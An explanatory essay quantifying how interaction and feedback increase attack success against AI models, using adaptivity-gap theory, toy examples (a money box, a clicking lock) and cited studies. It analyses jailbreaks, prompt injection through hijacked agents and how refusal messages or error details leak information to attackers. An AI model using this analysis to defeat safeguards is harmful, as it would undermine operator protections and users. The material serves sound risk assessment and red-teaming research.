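# How Much More Dangerous Interaction Makes an AI Model Than One-Shot Querying

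## What is being compared: one try, many tries, a fixed plan and a plan that adapts

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, produce text in response to text. The simplest way to use one is to send a request and take the answer. Much of their use, and of the worry about them, involves interaction, a series of steps in which the result of each step is available before the next one begins. Interaction comes in two kinds. In the first, a person or a program probes a model, reads its refusal and words the next request differently. In the second, the model itself acts on the world, for example by running a command or writing to a stranger, and uses the result to decide what to do next. A model set up to work in this way is an AI agent, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as a system that can "adaptively perform complex tasks, use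 tools, and interact with its environment".

Attackers can exploit both kinds of interaction. A jailbreak is an input or conversation that gets a model to do what its safeguards forbid. In prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material that an agent will read, such as a web page or an email, to make the agent act against its user. Developers look for both weaknesses by red-teaming, which means attacking a system, with permission, to find its faults. NIST, the US standards agency, has described one public red-teaming contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models.

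We can't tell from a total of that size how much of the danger comes from interaction itself. Someone who makes fifty attempts has fifty chances to succeed, even without reading the replies. The same person may also have a conversation that grows longer with each message, and fifty replies to learn from. We have to measure these advantages separately to find out how much the replies help.

### Four ways to use three turns

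In a toy example, a child's money box has a dial numbered 1 to 7 and opens at one secret number. The player has no reason to favour any number and gets three tries. After each wrong try, the child tells the player whether the secret number is higher or lower.

A *one-shot query* is a single request and a single answer. The player turns the dial once and has a 1/7 (14%) chance of opening the box.

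*Repeated sampling* means many independent tries at the same task, none of which uses the results of the others. If each try succeeds with probability p, then all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and at least one succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k.

A player who draws a number from a hat before each turn, and puts it back afterwards, opens the box within three turns with probability 1 − (6/7)³, or about 37%. Language models can be treated the same way because they normally pick their words partly at random, so the same request sent twice can yield two different answers.

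Repeated tries can defeat a safeguard that works most of the time. A jailbreak with a 1% chance of success per try has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent tries. When the chance of success per try, p, is small, an attacker needs roughly 0.7/p tries for an even chance, so a safeguard that cuts p to a tenth of its value only multiplies the number of tries needed by ten. Such a safeguard may still be worth having. NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, argues that testing before release can make an attack take more effort than would-be attackers are willing to spend.

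A high success rate over several attempts is not evidence that the attacker learnt from the failures. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* reports that prompt injection succeeds about half the time when attackers get ten attempts. A 6.7% chance of success on each attempt would produce that figure even if attackers ignored the replies.

The formula counts k tries as a success if any one of them succeeds. This helps the attacker only if they can tell which one it was, which requires a *checker*, a reliable test of whether a try has succeeded. The lid of the money box is a perfect checker, and so is a login prompt. Someone who extracts twenty different sets of instructions for a dangerous procedure, but lacks the training to tell which one is sound, has no checker. If they pick one of the twenty at random, it is right with probability p, the same as after one try.

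The formula also assumes that p is the same throughout, which is seldom true across a mixed set of tasks. When the US AI Safety Institute repeated its hijacking attacks on an agent several times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%, according to Weights & Biases' *US AISI's findings on agent hijacking evaluations*. If every attack had a 57% chance of success on each independent try, two tries would already have given 1 − 0.43², or 82%. The attacks must therefore have differed a great deal. Some worked nearly every time, so repetition added little, and others hardly ever worked. Applying the formula to an average p generally overstates what repetition will achieve over a varied set of targets.

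A *fixed sequence*, also called non-adaptive or open-loop, is a series of steps or messages that the attacker chooses before seeing any reply. With the money box, the gain over repeated sampling is modest. The player decides in advance on 2, 4 and 6, never repeats a number, and succeeds with probability 3/7, or 43%. With a language model, a fixed sequence also builds up context, because the model produces each new answer from the whole transcript, the full record of steps and replies so far. An attacker can write four messages beforehand that lead from a harmless topic to a forbidden one and send them in order whatever the model answers.

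The added context in a long conversation may help or hurt a model's performance, even if the user doesn't adapt to its replies. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) compared 15 models on tasks whose instructions arrived either in one message or piece by piece over several turns. Performance fell by 39% on average in the longer conversations, because the models made assumptions early, offered premature solutions and then relied on them. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) repeated the comparison on mathematical word problems and found that deleting the models' own earlier replies from the transcript restored part of the lost performance.

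An *adaptive strategy*, also called closed-loop, is a rule that chooses each step based on all earlier replies. The player first guesses 4, then guesses 6 if the reply is "higher" or 2 if it is "lower". The second reply leaves only one possible number, so three turns are always enough.

| Condition | What it adds | Chance of opening the box |
|---|---|---|
| One-shot query | – | 14% |
| Repeated sampling, three tries | more tries | 37% |
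| Fixed sequence of three | coordinated steps; with a model, accumulated context | 43% |
| Adaptive strategy, three steps | use of the replies | 100% |

The jump in the last row depends entirely on what the child calls out. If the child said only "wrong", the player would know no more after two failures than a fixed list already allows for, and the chance would fall back to 43%. *Partial feedback* raises it to 100%, which means anything a failed step reveals beyond the fact that the goal was not reached.

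### The adaptivity gap

Mathematicians who study sequential decisions represent a strategy as a decision tree. Bradac, Singla and Zuzic (2019) do this in *(Near) Optimal Adaptivity Gaps for Stochastic Multi-Value Probing* for problems in which each test, or probe, reveals the condition of one uncertain item. Each node of the tree is an item to probe, and each branch from it is a possible result, which determines the next probe. For the money box, 4 is at the top, 2 and 6 are below it, and 1, 3, 5 and 7 are at the bottom. A fixed sequence is a tree with only one path, since the next step is the same whichever reply arrives.

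Gupta, Nagarajan and Singla (2016), in *Adaptivity Gaps for Stochastic Probing*, give an example from marketing. A firm has a long list of email addresses, some of them dead, and may write to only a limited number of them. If one of a person's addresses turns out to be live, it makes little sense to try that person's other address. The firm can write to somebody else instead if it adapts its plan as results come in, but not if it fixed its list in advance.

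The *adaptivity gap* is the ratio between the two at the same budget:

adaptivity gap = (expected value of the best adaptive strategy) / (expected value of the best fixed sequence).

For the money box with three turns, the gap is 1 divided by 3/7, or about 2.3. The gap changes with the number of turns, so its definition has to include that number, and a statement that feedback doubles an attacker's success is incomplete without it. With one turn there is no reply to use, and the gap is 1. With two turns an adaptive player can reach three of the seven numbers and a player with a fixed list only two, so the gap is 1.5. The gap peaks at three turns and then shrinks, to 7/4 with four turns and 7/5 with five. At seven turns both players are certain to win, and the gap is 1 again.

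When the value is a probability of success, the ratio also has an upper limit. If the best fixed sequence already succeeds 60% of the time, feedback cannot raise the ratio above 1/0.6, or about 1.67. The ratio can be large only when fixed plans mostly fail. A large ratio does not necessarily mean a large danger, since a hundredfold improvement on a one-in-a-million chance is still only one in ten thousand.

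In theorems, the phrase usually refers to a whole class of problems. Bradac and colleagues define the gap as the largest ratio that any problem in the class can have, so it describes the worst case, and the typical ratio may be much smaller. For some classes the gap is a small constant, and for others it has no limit. Papers differ on which value is the numerator. *Delegated Stochastic Probing* (Bechtel and Dughmi, 2020) divides the non-adaptive value by the adaptive one, so the gap is at most 1. Under that convention, the money box has a gap of 3/7.

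Sometimes the goal is fixed and the question is how much effort it takes to reach it, as with an intruder who will keep going until they break into the server. Agarwal, Assadi and Khanna (2018), in *Stochastic Submodular Cover with Limited Adaptivity*, therefore invert the fraction and define the gap as the expected cost of the best non-adaptive strategy divided by that of the best adaptive one. Their non-adaptive strategy is an order of steps that the attacker sets beforehand and follows until the goal is reached. The attacker uses the result of each step only to decide whether to stop, which requires a checker.

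For the money box, a player who works through the seven numbers in a fixed order needs 4 turns on average. The adaptive player needs one turn for one of the numbers, two for two of them and three for the remaining four, which averages 17/7, or about 2.4. The fixed-order player therefore needs about 1.65 times as many turns, while the value ratio for the same box and child is 2.3. Both ratios are correct, but they measure different things, so they should be labelled when they appear together.

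Under either definition the gap is never below 1, because every fixed sequence is also an adaptive strategy that takes the same next step whatever the reply. The best adaptive strategy is therefore at least as good as the best fixed sequence. Kratsios, Neuman and Petersen (2026) prove a version of this in *Adaptivity Under Realizability Constraints* for learners that query an unknown function. For any learner with fixed queries, they construct an adaptive learner that makes the same queries whatever the answers, so its error is identical.

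A similar argument shows that repeated sampling can do no better on average than the best fixed sequence. If a player draws three numbers from a hat before the game begins, the draw picks a fixed sequence at random, and the average result over such draws cannot beat the result of the best sequence. For chatbots, this is guaranteed only if the fixed sequence can also start new conversations, because each independent try begins with a new conversation, a *reset* that returns the model to its starting state. Without that option, the fixed sequence has to continue with its accumulated context, and repeated sampling may well beat it.

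### Why a real attacker may do worse by adapting

The proof compares the best adaptive plan with the best fixed plan. Agarwal and colleagues state that "best" here allows unlimited computing power, so the only obstacle is uncertainty about the world. No real attacker has unlimited computing power. Gupta and colleagues note that the optimal adaptive plan is a tree that may be exponentially large, hard to store and harder to find. With two possible replies at each step, a plan for thirty steps can have over a billion nodes. They also note that the steps of an adaptive plan have to run one after another, while a fixed list can run all at once.

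An attacker who cannot work out the right next step may gain nothing from the replies, even when they determine what that step is. Kratsios and colleagues construct a case in which a learner may query a function at N points. The first N − 1 replies together determine where the last piece of information is hidden, but finding that point takes a very complicated calculation. A learner with unlimited computing power does the calculation, queries the point and recovers the function exactly. A neural network of limited size cannot find the point, and its worst-case error is no better than that of a learner with fixed queries. It need not be worse either, because the network can still use a fixed list.

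An attacker who sees replies can do worse than a fixed plan only if it cannot ignore them or unwisely chooses not to. This can easily happen to language models, because a failed attempt stays in the transcript and influences the next output whether or not it contains anything useful. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured the effect on six very small models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). After a tool call failed and the error message was added to the transcript, the probability that the models would repeat that call, measured over a fixed set of candidate calls, rose from 0.06 to 0.54.

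*Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026) compared retries with feedback to blind retries. Models from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters wrote short programs, and when a program failed its tests they had up to eight further tries. In one condition the model received its failed program and the test results. In another it received only the original request again. The smallest model solved 56.6% of the tasks on the first try, 68.8% after retries with feedback and 74.9% after blind retries. Feedback was therefore 12 percentage points better than a single try but 6 points worse than the same number of blind retries. Showing the model its failed program with only a notice that it was wrong worked exactly as well as including the real test results. The harm came from showing the model its failed program, which it then reproduced almost unchanged in a third to two thirds of retries, depending on the model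 and the condition.

These are small models, and the penalty shrinks as they improve. Verma found a statistical tie at 7 billion parameters, and across six configurations the quality of the first attempt predicted the size of the penalty almost perfectly. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) compared repair with resampling on models from 2024 and 2025 and found that the better choice depends on the model. A strong model may therefore still gain from seeing an error message.

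Even with stronger models, an agent can be worse value than independent attempts. In *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning*, Dong and Shigida (2026) gave several models, including OpenAI's o3, 216 programming contest problems and used the contest's own judge to check the solutions. They compared independent attempts, a single agent that could execute and debug its code, and three separate agent runs that split the single agent's budget. The independent attempts solved more problems at any given cost, and also at any given number of calls to the model. The agents' faults included repeatedly making small changes to an approach that was wrong from the start.

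Their criterion for choosing between methods follows from the formula for independent tries. If one run costs c and succeeds with probability p, a budget C buys C/c runs, which all fail with probability (1 − p)^(C/c). The best method is therefore the one with the largest value of −ln(1 − p)/c. Suppose an agent run succeeds half the time and costs as much as ten single calls, each of which succeeds one time in ten. The ten calls succeed at least once with probability 65%, so they are the better choice, even though one agent run is five times as likely to succeed as one call.

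Each problem statement in that study contained everything needed for a solution, so there was little to learn about the world from a failed run. Dong and Shigida note that agents have shown clear advantages in software engineering, where they have to find their way around unfamiliar files. Builders of coding agents have mostly relied on feedback. Of the nine model-driven agents whose code *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) examined, six refine a single attempt and never start over.

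This shows how far actual strategies fall short of the best ones, but the adaptivity gap itself is still at least 1. Because fixed plans also fall short, the ratio measured in an experiment can be higher or lower than the true gap.

### Seeing the result and being able to act

So far the player has been able to turn the dial. Suppose instead that the player can only propose numbers by telephone and hear "higher", "lower" or "right". After three guesses, this player knows the secret number for certain but has no money, because they can't open the box. A second player stands at the box and can turn the dial but can't hear the answers. By trying 2, 4 and 6, this player gets the money 43% of the time.

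The standard formal model of an agent separates the actions available to it from how it uses what it observes. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes an environment by a hidden state, a set of possible actions, a rule for how each action changes the state, and a separate rule for what the agent observes. The agent's policy maps the history of actions and observations to the next action. A fixed sequence is a policy that ignores the observations. The adaptivity gap is therefore the difference that using observations makes when the set of actions stays the same. Giving a model a terminal or a bank account enlarges the set of actions, which can raise the danger of both fixed and adaptive strategies.

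Jailbreaks and prompt injections differ in who can adapt. A person jailbreaking a chatbot may have been able to adapt over dozens of messages, but the chatbot only produces text, which the person still has to act on. With prompt injection, the attacker may have to write the hidden instructions once, plant them on a web page and wait, without ever seeing a reply. For the attacker, this is a one-shot query. But the agent that picks up the instructions can use its user's mail account and adapt on the attacker's behalf, for example by trying another folder if the first one is empty.

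In practice, most steps an agent takes both give it information and change something. A command returns output and alters the machine. An intruder who fails to log in learns something about the account, and the account's owner learns something about the intruder. If a model that answers one question does less harm than an agent with forty steps and a terminal, the difference may come from the number of steps, the longer transcript, the replies the agent receives or the terminal. Comparing the agent with a script that runs forty prewritten commands in the same terminal isolates the effect of the replies.

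## When seeing results helps by at most a constant factor

How much worse the script does than the agent depends on what the replies contain. The least informative replies show only whether the attacker has reached the goal. Adapting to these replies gains the attacker nothing, so a well-chosen script does as well as the agent.

### When the only reply is "not yet"

Any adaptive strategy with a budget of k steps must fix its first step, a₁, before any reply arrives. If a₁ reaches the goal, the attack ends. Otherwise the reply is "not yet", and the strategy prescribes a second step, a₂. If a₂ also fails, the reply is again "not yet", and the strategy prescribes a₃. Each further step follows only if every earlier reply was "not yet", so the decision tree is a single path with an exit at each step that could succeed.

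A second attacker who cannot see the replies can follow the steps on that path as a fixed list, a₁ to aₖ. Whatever the state of the world, the two attackers take identical steps up to the first success, so either both reach the goal or neither does. If the adaptive strategy also makes random choices, it is a random mixture of such lists and cannot do better than the best of them. The adaptivity gap is therefore exactly 1, provided that later steps cannot undo a success. An attacker who might crash a server after breaking into it needs a checker to know when to stop.

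The proof doesn't require the tries to be independent. It holds even when they are correlated, so that the tester can learn from a failure. Suppose a chatbot's operator runs one of two filters, X with probability 60% or Y with probability 40%, and a tester has two tries. Prompt A gets past X 50% of the time and prompt B 45% of the time, independently of each other, but neither ever gets past Y. Prompt C gets past Y 60% of the time and never gets past X. On a single try, A succeeds with probability 30%, B with 27% and C with 24%.

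A tester who lists the two individually best prompts, A and B, succeeds 43.5% of the time. A tester who sees A fail can infer that Y is now the likelier filter, at 57%, and switch to C, which raises the overall success rate to 54%. The fixed list "A, then C" also succeeds 54% of the time, without any feedback. The second prompt matters only if the first fails, so the tester can choose it in advance by assuming that failure.

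Any gain from adapting towards a single goal must therefore come from partial feedback. An attacker can use a refusal that mentions a particular rule, an unusually slow answer or an error message to tell different kinds of failure apart and choose the best next step for each. An operator who returned the same refusal after the same delay every time would remove this advantage, though not the advantage of making many attempts. If an adaptive attacker does better than a fixed list of attempts in an experiment where all failures look alike, the list was poorly chosen.

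### Several weaknesses and a limited number of tests

Reports of success become useful once the attacker has more than one goal, because the attacker can then see where further effort would be wasted. Mathematicians study this case as *stochastic probing*. Each of n items is active with a known probability, independently of the others, and probing an item reveals whether it is active. A rule limits which items the tester may probe, for instance at most k, and a function f gives the value of the active items found. In a red-teaming exercise, the items might be suspected weaknesses, and f might count the services the tester can break into.

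This f has diminishing returns, since a second hole in the mail server adds nothing once the tester is inside. The technical term is *submodular*. A function is submodular if, whenever the set B contains the set A,

f(A ∪ {e}) − f(A) ≥ f(B ∪ {e}) − f(B)

for every item e outside B. It is monotone if extra items never lower the value.

Suppose two services, mail and files, each have many suspected weaknesses. Each suspicion is right with probability 1/2, and the tester has three tests. With the best fixed plan, the tester spends two tests on one service and one on the other, and breaks into 0.75 + 0.5 = 1.25 services on average. An adaptive tester always tests a service it has not yet broken into. Three such tests produce no success with probability 1/8, one with probability 3/8, and at least two with probability 1/2, for an average of 3/8 + 2 × 1/2 = 1.375 services. The gap, measured as the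 ratio of the two averages, is 1.1.

Feedback helps so little here because the probabilities of the weaknesses are known and independent, and the result of one test doesn't change the probabilities of those still untested. The tester learns only what they already have, which saves the tests that a fixed plan would waste on a service already open.

The saving grows with the number of services. Suppose there are ten services, each suspected weakness has a one-in-ten chance of working, and the tester has 100 tests. The best fixed plan gives each service ten tests and opens 10 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰), or about 6.5 services. By chance, some services have two or three working weaknesses among those ten, and more than a third have none. The adaptive tester leaves each service after the first success and opens about 8.8, or 1.35 times as many. With 100 services, a one-in-100 chance and 10,000 tests, the gap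 grows to 1.51 times.

As the numbers grow, the ratio approaches e/(e − 1), or about 1.58, where e is the base of natural logarithms. *Maximizing Stochastic Monotone Submodular Functions* (Asadpour and Nazerzadeh, 2009) uses this family of examples and proves that the ratio can never be larger if the items are independent, the value is monotone and submodular, and the limit on probing is a *matroid*. In a matroid, every subset of a permissible set is permissible, and a smaller permissible set can always gain some item from a larger one and remain permissible. Standard examples are "at most k items" and "at most one item from each group". Under these conditions, some fixed list always achieves at least 63% of the best adaptive value.

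Items may also have graded results, such as partial access to a server, as long as a better result never lowers the value. *Discrete Stochastic Submodular Maximization* (2015) points out that this is a stronger form of monotonicity than some related work assumes. The bound still holds if the tester may probe the same item repeatedly and keep the best result, because each repeat counts as a separate copy of the item. So it covers repeated sampling of a language model if the samples are independent and their odds are known. Qiu and Singla (2022), in *Submodular Dominance and Applications*, extend the bound beyond matroids to limits that let the tester pick items at random so that picking one makes the others less likely.

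An attacker with ordinary computing power can also find good fixed lists. Asadpour and Nazerzadeh describe an efficient method that finds a list worth almost 63% of the best adaptive strategy. The obvious way to adapt, always testing the item with the largest expected gain, guarantees the same 63% when only the number of tests is limited, but only 50% for matroid constraints in general.

### Following the adaptive plan without looking

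Many limits restrict the order of tests as well as their number. For example, an intruder may have to enter the office network before they can test the payroll server. A limit is *prefix-closed* if the tester may stop at any point, meaning that every initial part of an allowed sequence is also allowed. For monotone submodular values under any such limit, Gupta and colleagues proved that the gap is at most 3, and Bradac and colleagues later showed the worst case is exactly 2.

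Both proofs turn the adaptive tree into a fixed list in the same way. Before interacting with the target, the tester simulates a run through the tree. At each item, they draw a random result with the correct probabilities and follow the matching branch until the path ends. The items on this path form the fixed list, and the tester then probes all of them for real.

With the two services, suppose that the tree tests mail until it opens and then files until they open. Four paths are equally likely:

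| Pretend results of the first two tests | List | Real expected value |
|---|---|---|
| success, success | mail, files | 1 |
| success, failure | mail, files, files | 1.25 |
| failure, success | mail, mail, files | 1.25 |
| failure, failure | mail, mail, mail | 0.875 |

The average is about 1.09, which is 80% of the adaptive value of 1.375. At least one list must achieve at least the average, and in this example two reach 1.25.

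Bradac and colleagues show that the average never falls below half by going down the tree one item at a time. Let I be the pretend result of the first item and R its real result, drawn independently from the same distribution. The adaptive tester, for whom I is real, gains f(I) and goes into the branch for I. The tester with the list gains f(R) but goes into the same branch, because the list follows the pretend results. The two testers now hold different results, so they are difficult to compare directly. Bradac and colleagues solve this with two adjustments, both of which favour the adaptive tester.

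1. Give the adaptive tester R as a present. This cannot hurt, since the value is monotone. By diminishing returns, I and R together are worth at most f(I) + f(R), and because the two have the same distribution, this averages 2f(R).
2. Treat the tester with the list as if they already held I, but give them no credit for it. By diminishing returns, this can only reduce what later items add.

Both testers now hold I and R and face the same remaining branch. The adaptive tester has collected at most 2f(R) on average and the tester with the list f(R), a ratio of at most 2. The remaining branch is one step shorter, so the same argument applies to it, and so on down to the last item. Adding up the steps gives

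value of the random list ≥ ½ × value of the adaptive strategy.

Gupta and colleagues had handled a whole run of failures at a time, and joining the runs together raised their bound from 2 to 3. Bradac and colleagues also allow more than two possible results per item, which leaves the bound unchanged.

An example shows that 2 is the best possible bound. In terms of intrusion, it describes someone who works through a series of targets and cannot go back. Each attempt succeeds with a small probability ε, and only one success per target counts. The first target is worth 1, and a later one is worth (1 − ε)^t if the intruder has made t attempts before starting on it. An intruder with a fixed plan who makes k attempts on the first target gains 1 − (1 − ε)^k on average, and then faces the same problem at (1 − ε)^k times the scale. The total value V therefore satisfies

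V = 1 − (1 − ε)^k + (1 − ε)^k V,

and V = 1 whatever k is. An adaptive intruder moves on as soon as an attempt succeeds, and the corresponding equation gives V = 2 − ε. With ε = 0.1 the gap is 1.9, and it approaches 2 as ε shrinks.

The gap is also bounded by a constant for some values that extra items can lower, as when two break-ins together set off an alarm. Gupta and colleagues prove that the gap is at most 40 if the value is submodular and never negative, and the tester may discard finds that lower the value at the end. They did not try to make this number small.

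### How well real attacks meet the conditions

Attacks on a single AI system are unlikely to be independent. The same training and filters apply to any two prompts sent to the same chatbot, so the failure of one is evidence about the other. Results are also linked when a tester does not know how well a family of prompts works, because each result is then evidence about the whole family. Independence is more plausible for weaknesses in unrelated products from different makers.

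The bound can fail badly when the outcomes of different tests are not independent. Suppose ten services run identical software, which has exactly one of ten possible flaws, all equally likely, and the tester has 20 tests. In any fixed plan of 20 different tests, each test has a one in ten chance of success, so the plan opens two services on average. An adaptive tester tries the flaws one after another on the first service, finds the right one within ten tests, and uses it on the other nine. This opens all ten services, for a gap of 5. With n services, n possible flaws and 2n tests, the gap is n/2. Asadpour and Nazerzadeh give an example with the same growth, in which probing one nearly worthless item reveals which of n others holds a large prize. With two probes, the gap is at least n/2.

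The gap is large here because there are ten goals, and the first success supplies the means to reach the other nine. Correlation between the tries is not enough to produce such a gap. If the tester needed to open only one service and heard only "not yet" after each failure, the gap would be 1 again, however strongly the tries were correlated.

The bounds also assume a fixed budget within which tests are free. Asadpour and Nazerzadeh show that the gap has no limit if the cost of each test is subtracted from the value. In their example, a single prize is worth 1, and each probe wins it with probability p and costs −(1 − p) ln(1 − p). For p = 0.1, the cost is about 0.095. The best fixed plan is to probe once, for an average profit of 0.005, because a second probe costs more than it adds. A tester who continues until a probe succeeds needs ten probes on average and makes an average profit of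 0.052, ten times as much.

The only feedback in this example is success or failure, and its only benefit is that the attacker knows when to stop. An attacker with a list written in advance and a checker would do equally well. The gap is therefore 1 if a fixed plan may stop early and 10 if it may not. Something similar applies to an attacker who must reach a set goal and measures the effort it takes. This is a covering problem, and the limits on the gap are different.

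Diminishing returns describe a search for as many separate weaknesses as possible fairly well, but they are a worse description when finds are valuable only in combination. An intruder may discover pieces of several routes to a database but can take only one, so the value of the finds is that of the best route. Functions of this form, the maximum of several sums, are called *XOS*, and the number of sums is their width, W. Suppose that one route needs a and b, worth 1 each, and another needs only c, also worth 1. Finding a adds nothing if the intruder has only c, but it adds 1 if the intruder has both b and c, so returns have increased.

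With a single route, the value is a sum and the gap is 1, because each item's expected contribution is the same whatever the tester has seen. With W routes, Gupta and colleagues prove that the gap is at most of order log W. They also construct a case that nearly reaches this bound, a tree of depth k in which every junction has k branches. Each branch is active with probability 1/k, and the value is the largest number of active branches on any one route from top to bottom. The tester may probe only the branches that touch a single route. An adaptive tester probes all the branches at a junction, follows an active one if there is any, and collects at least 0.63k on average. A fixed plan collects at most 2 on average, 1 from its own route and at most 1 from branches beside it.

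This gap grows without limit, but very slowly. For k = 10, the tree has about 11 billion branches and the adaptive tester collects about 6.5, so the gap is at least 3.2. The gap still grows in proportion to k/log k if the tester may probe any k² branches instead of being restricted to one route.

### How the bound weakens under general limits

Gupta and colleagues conjectured that the gap stays below some power of log n for XOS functions of any width. Li, Liu and Zhang proved this in *Adaptivity Gaps for Stochastic Probing with Subadditive Functions* (2025). Their bound was roughly log n when each item is worth either 0 or 1, and roughly (log n)² for other values. It was unclear whether a better proof could reduce the second bound.

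*Secretary, Prophet, and Stochastic Probing via Big-Decisions-First* (Rubinstein and Singla, 2026) constructs a case where seeing results helps by a factor of order (log n / log log n)², so the upper bound cannot be improved except by smaller factors. The rule for what the tester may probe and the rule for which finds count together must both be *downward-closed*, meaning that every part of a permissible set is permissible, but are otherwise unrestricted.

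Their construction is a tree with L layers, where L is of order log n / log log n. The top layer holds a few valuable items, and each layer below holds more items of lower value, so that a complete route through any one layer is worth 1. Each item is active with probability 2/L², and each junction has L² branches. An adaptive tester therefore finds an active branch at a constant share of junctions, so it collects a constant amount from each layer, or about L in total. A fixed plan finds only a 2/L² share of its own route active, so it collects about 2/L from that route over all layers. It might still gain from branches that also lie on other routes, so Rubinstein and Singla use an error-correcting code to keep the overlap between routes small. The ratio of the adaptive tester's total to the fixed plan's is then of order L².

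The adaptive tester gains by settling the valuable choices first and then fitting the many small ones to the results. Under the same limits on probing, the gap is at most 2 for submodular values, so the increase in the gap comes from the rule for what can be counted together.

| Value of what the tester finds | Limit on probing | Worst-case gap for independent items | Proved by |
|---|---|---|---|
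| monotone submodular | matroid | exactly e/(e − 1), about 1.58 | Asadpour and Nazerzadeh |
| monotone submodular | prefix-closed | exactly 2 | Bradac and colleagues |
| submodular, not monotone, harmful finds discarded | prefix-closed | at most 40 | Gupta and colleagues |
| XOS of width W | prefix-closed | at most of order log W | Gupta and colleagues |
| XOS of any width | downward-closed | at least of order (log n / log log n)² | Rubinstein and Singla |

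The last row describes growth for very large n, so it is of little use for an exercise with a few thousand suspected weaknesses. The construction with L layers needs L^(2L) to be much smaller than n^0.1, so even three layers require more than 10²⁸ items. A chatbot can receive that many different messages, since seven words from a vocabulary of ten thousand already make 10²⁸ strings. But the theorem also requires independence, and the model's responses to similar strings are far from independent.

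With XOS functions, partial success still has some value. In many attacks it has none, because the attacker needs a working weakness at every stage, and the gap between adaptive and fixed plans can then be large even when items are independent. Gupta and colleagues consider k types of item, each item active with probability 1/2, a budget of 4k probes, and a value of 1 only if the tester finds an active item of every type. The best fixed plan probes four items of each type and succeeds with probability (15/16)^k. An adaptive tester needs about two probes per type on average, so it can spend the spare ones on types where the first probes fail. The fixed plan succeeds 52% of the time with ten types and 0.16% with 100, while the adaptive tester almost always succeeds in both cases.

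## When the advantage of seeing results has no limit

A tester who needs one weakness of every type uses feedback only to decide where to direct the remaining probes. Feedback helps far more when it also identifies the right choice at each step, so that later steps can build on that choice.

### A lock that clicks

A lock has four wheels with ten digits each, and one of the 10,000 combinations opens it. A try means setting the wheels and pulling the shackle. The lock is badly made, so a wheel clicks when it reaches its correct digit. A thief who listens moves the first wheel one digit per try until it clicks, leaves it there and does the same with the next. Each wheel takes between one and ten tries, or 5.5 on average, so the whole lock takes 22 tries on average and never more than 40.

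On a well-made lock, the thief learns only whether the shackle opens, so 40 tries cover 40 of the 10,000 combinations and succeed 0.4% of the time. Adapting is no better than following a list when a reply means only "not yet". A deaf thief with the clicking lock has the same 0.4% chance, so the adaptivity gap for that lock at 40 tries is 1/0.004, or 250. The gap in effort is similar, since working through a list of all the combinations takes 5,000.5 tries on average, about 227 times as many as listening.

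With L wheels and S digits on each, listening takes at most S·L tries, while the number of combinations is S^L. An extra wheel adds ten tries for the thief who listens and multiplies the number of combinations by ten. At a budget of S·L tries the gap is

S^L / (S·L) = S^(L−1) / L,

which is 250 for four wheels, about 17,000 for six and 100 million for ten. No constant limits it.

The constant bounds of 1.58 and 2 require independent items and a value with diminishing returns. Suppose each combination is an item. For any given secret, a set of tries is worth 1 if it contains the right combination and 0 otherwise, and this value has diminishing returns. But the items are not independent, because if the first wheel makes no sound at 3, the thief can rule out all thousand combinations that begin with 3.

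The clicks also make some of the remaining tries more likely to open the lock. The combination 4719 has a one in 10,000 chance at the start, and a one in ten chance once the first three wheels have clicked at 4, 7 and 1. *Adaptive Submodularity* (Golovin and Krause, 2010) defines an objective as adaptive submodular if the expected gain from an item never rises as results come in, so opening the lock is not adaptive submodular.

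### What the reply gives away

Most computer systems return error messages, and some messages reveal more than others. *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2026) analyses a problem with the same structure as the lock. A learner has to find a hidden chain of L reasoning steps, each with S possibilities, and earns a reward only if every step is correct. The paper compares four kinds of reply, from a bare verdict to a full demonstration.

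The *transfer eluder dimension* measures how difficult the problem is for the learner. The learner starts with a set of hypotheses about the hidden answer and discards those that the replies contradict. A try is informative if two hypotheses that fit all the replies so far disagree about its reward by more than a small tolerance. The transfer eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence of tries in which each try is informative when it is made. If this number is small, a few replies settle which tries would earn the reward.

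With a bare verdict, the sequence can run through nearly all 10,000 combinations of the lock, because any untried combination might be the right one. If the reply gives the position of the first wrong digit, the learner can fail at each wheel at most ten times before repeating a digit it knows is wrong, so the sequence has at most 41 tries, ten for each wheel and one for the correct combination. If the reply also gives the correct digit, each informative try must get further along the lock before its first error, so there can be at most four. With a full demonstration, the learner has nothing left to learn after one try.

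The second column of the table gives the results of Xu and colleagues. The other figures come from calculations for a thief who sets all four of the lock's wheels on every try.

| Reply to a wrong combination | Transfer eluder dimension | Average tries for the lock | Most tries | Adaptivity gap in average effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| only that it is wrong | order S^L | 5,000.5 | 10,000 | 1 |
| position of the first wrong digit | order S·L | 19 | 37 | 263 |
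| first wrong digit, with its correction | order L | 4.6 | 5 | 1,087 |
| the whole correct combination | constant | 2 | 2 | 2,500 |

The second average is 19 rather than 22 because the try that finds the right digit on one wheel also tests a digit on the next. A thief with a fixed list cannot use the replies, and so needs 5,000.5 tries on average in every row. The last column is 5,000.5 divided by the adaptive average.

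A compiler that reports the first faulty line of a program gives the second kind of reply, and one that also suggests a fix gives the third. Similarly, a chatbot's refusal can show the user where the error is by naming the offending phrase, or supply the correction by offering acceptable wording.

Replies can also contain feedback on every step at once. Xu and colleagues consider a secret string of L zeros and ones, with a reply that marks each digit right or wrong. A single try then reveals the whole string, because every wrong digit has only one alternative. With 20 digits, the learner succeeds by the second try, but could need up to 1,048,576 tries if the reply showed only whether the whole string was right.

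Xu and colleagues use the transfer eluder dimension to bound how much reward a suitable learner loses while learning, so it gives an upper limit on difficulty, but that limit can be far too high. If a reply reveals the best action but nothing about the rewards of the others, the dimension can be infinite, even though the learner needs only one reply. A learner would learn nothing from random text, so the bound also assumes that the learner can tell which hypotheses a reply contradicts, and that replies do not systematically mislead.

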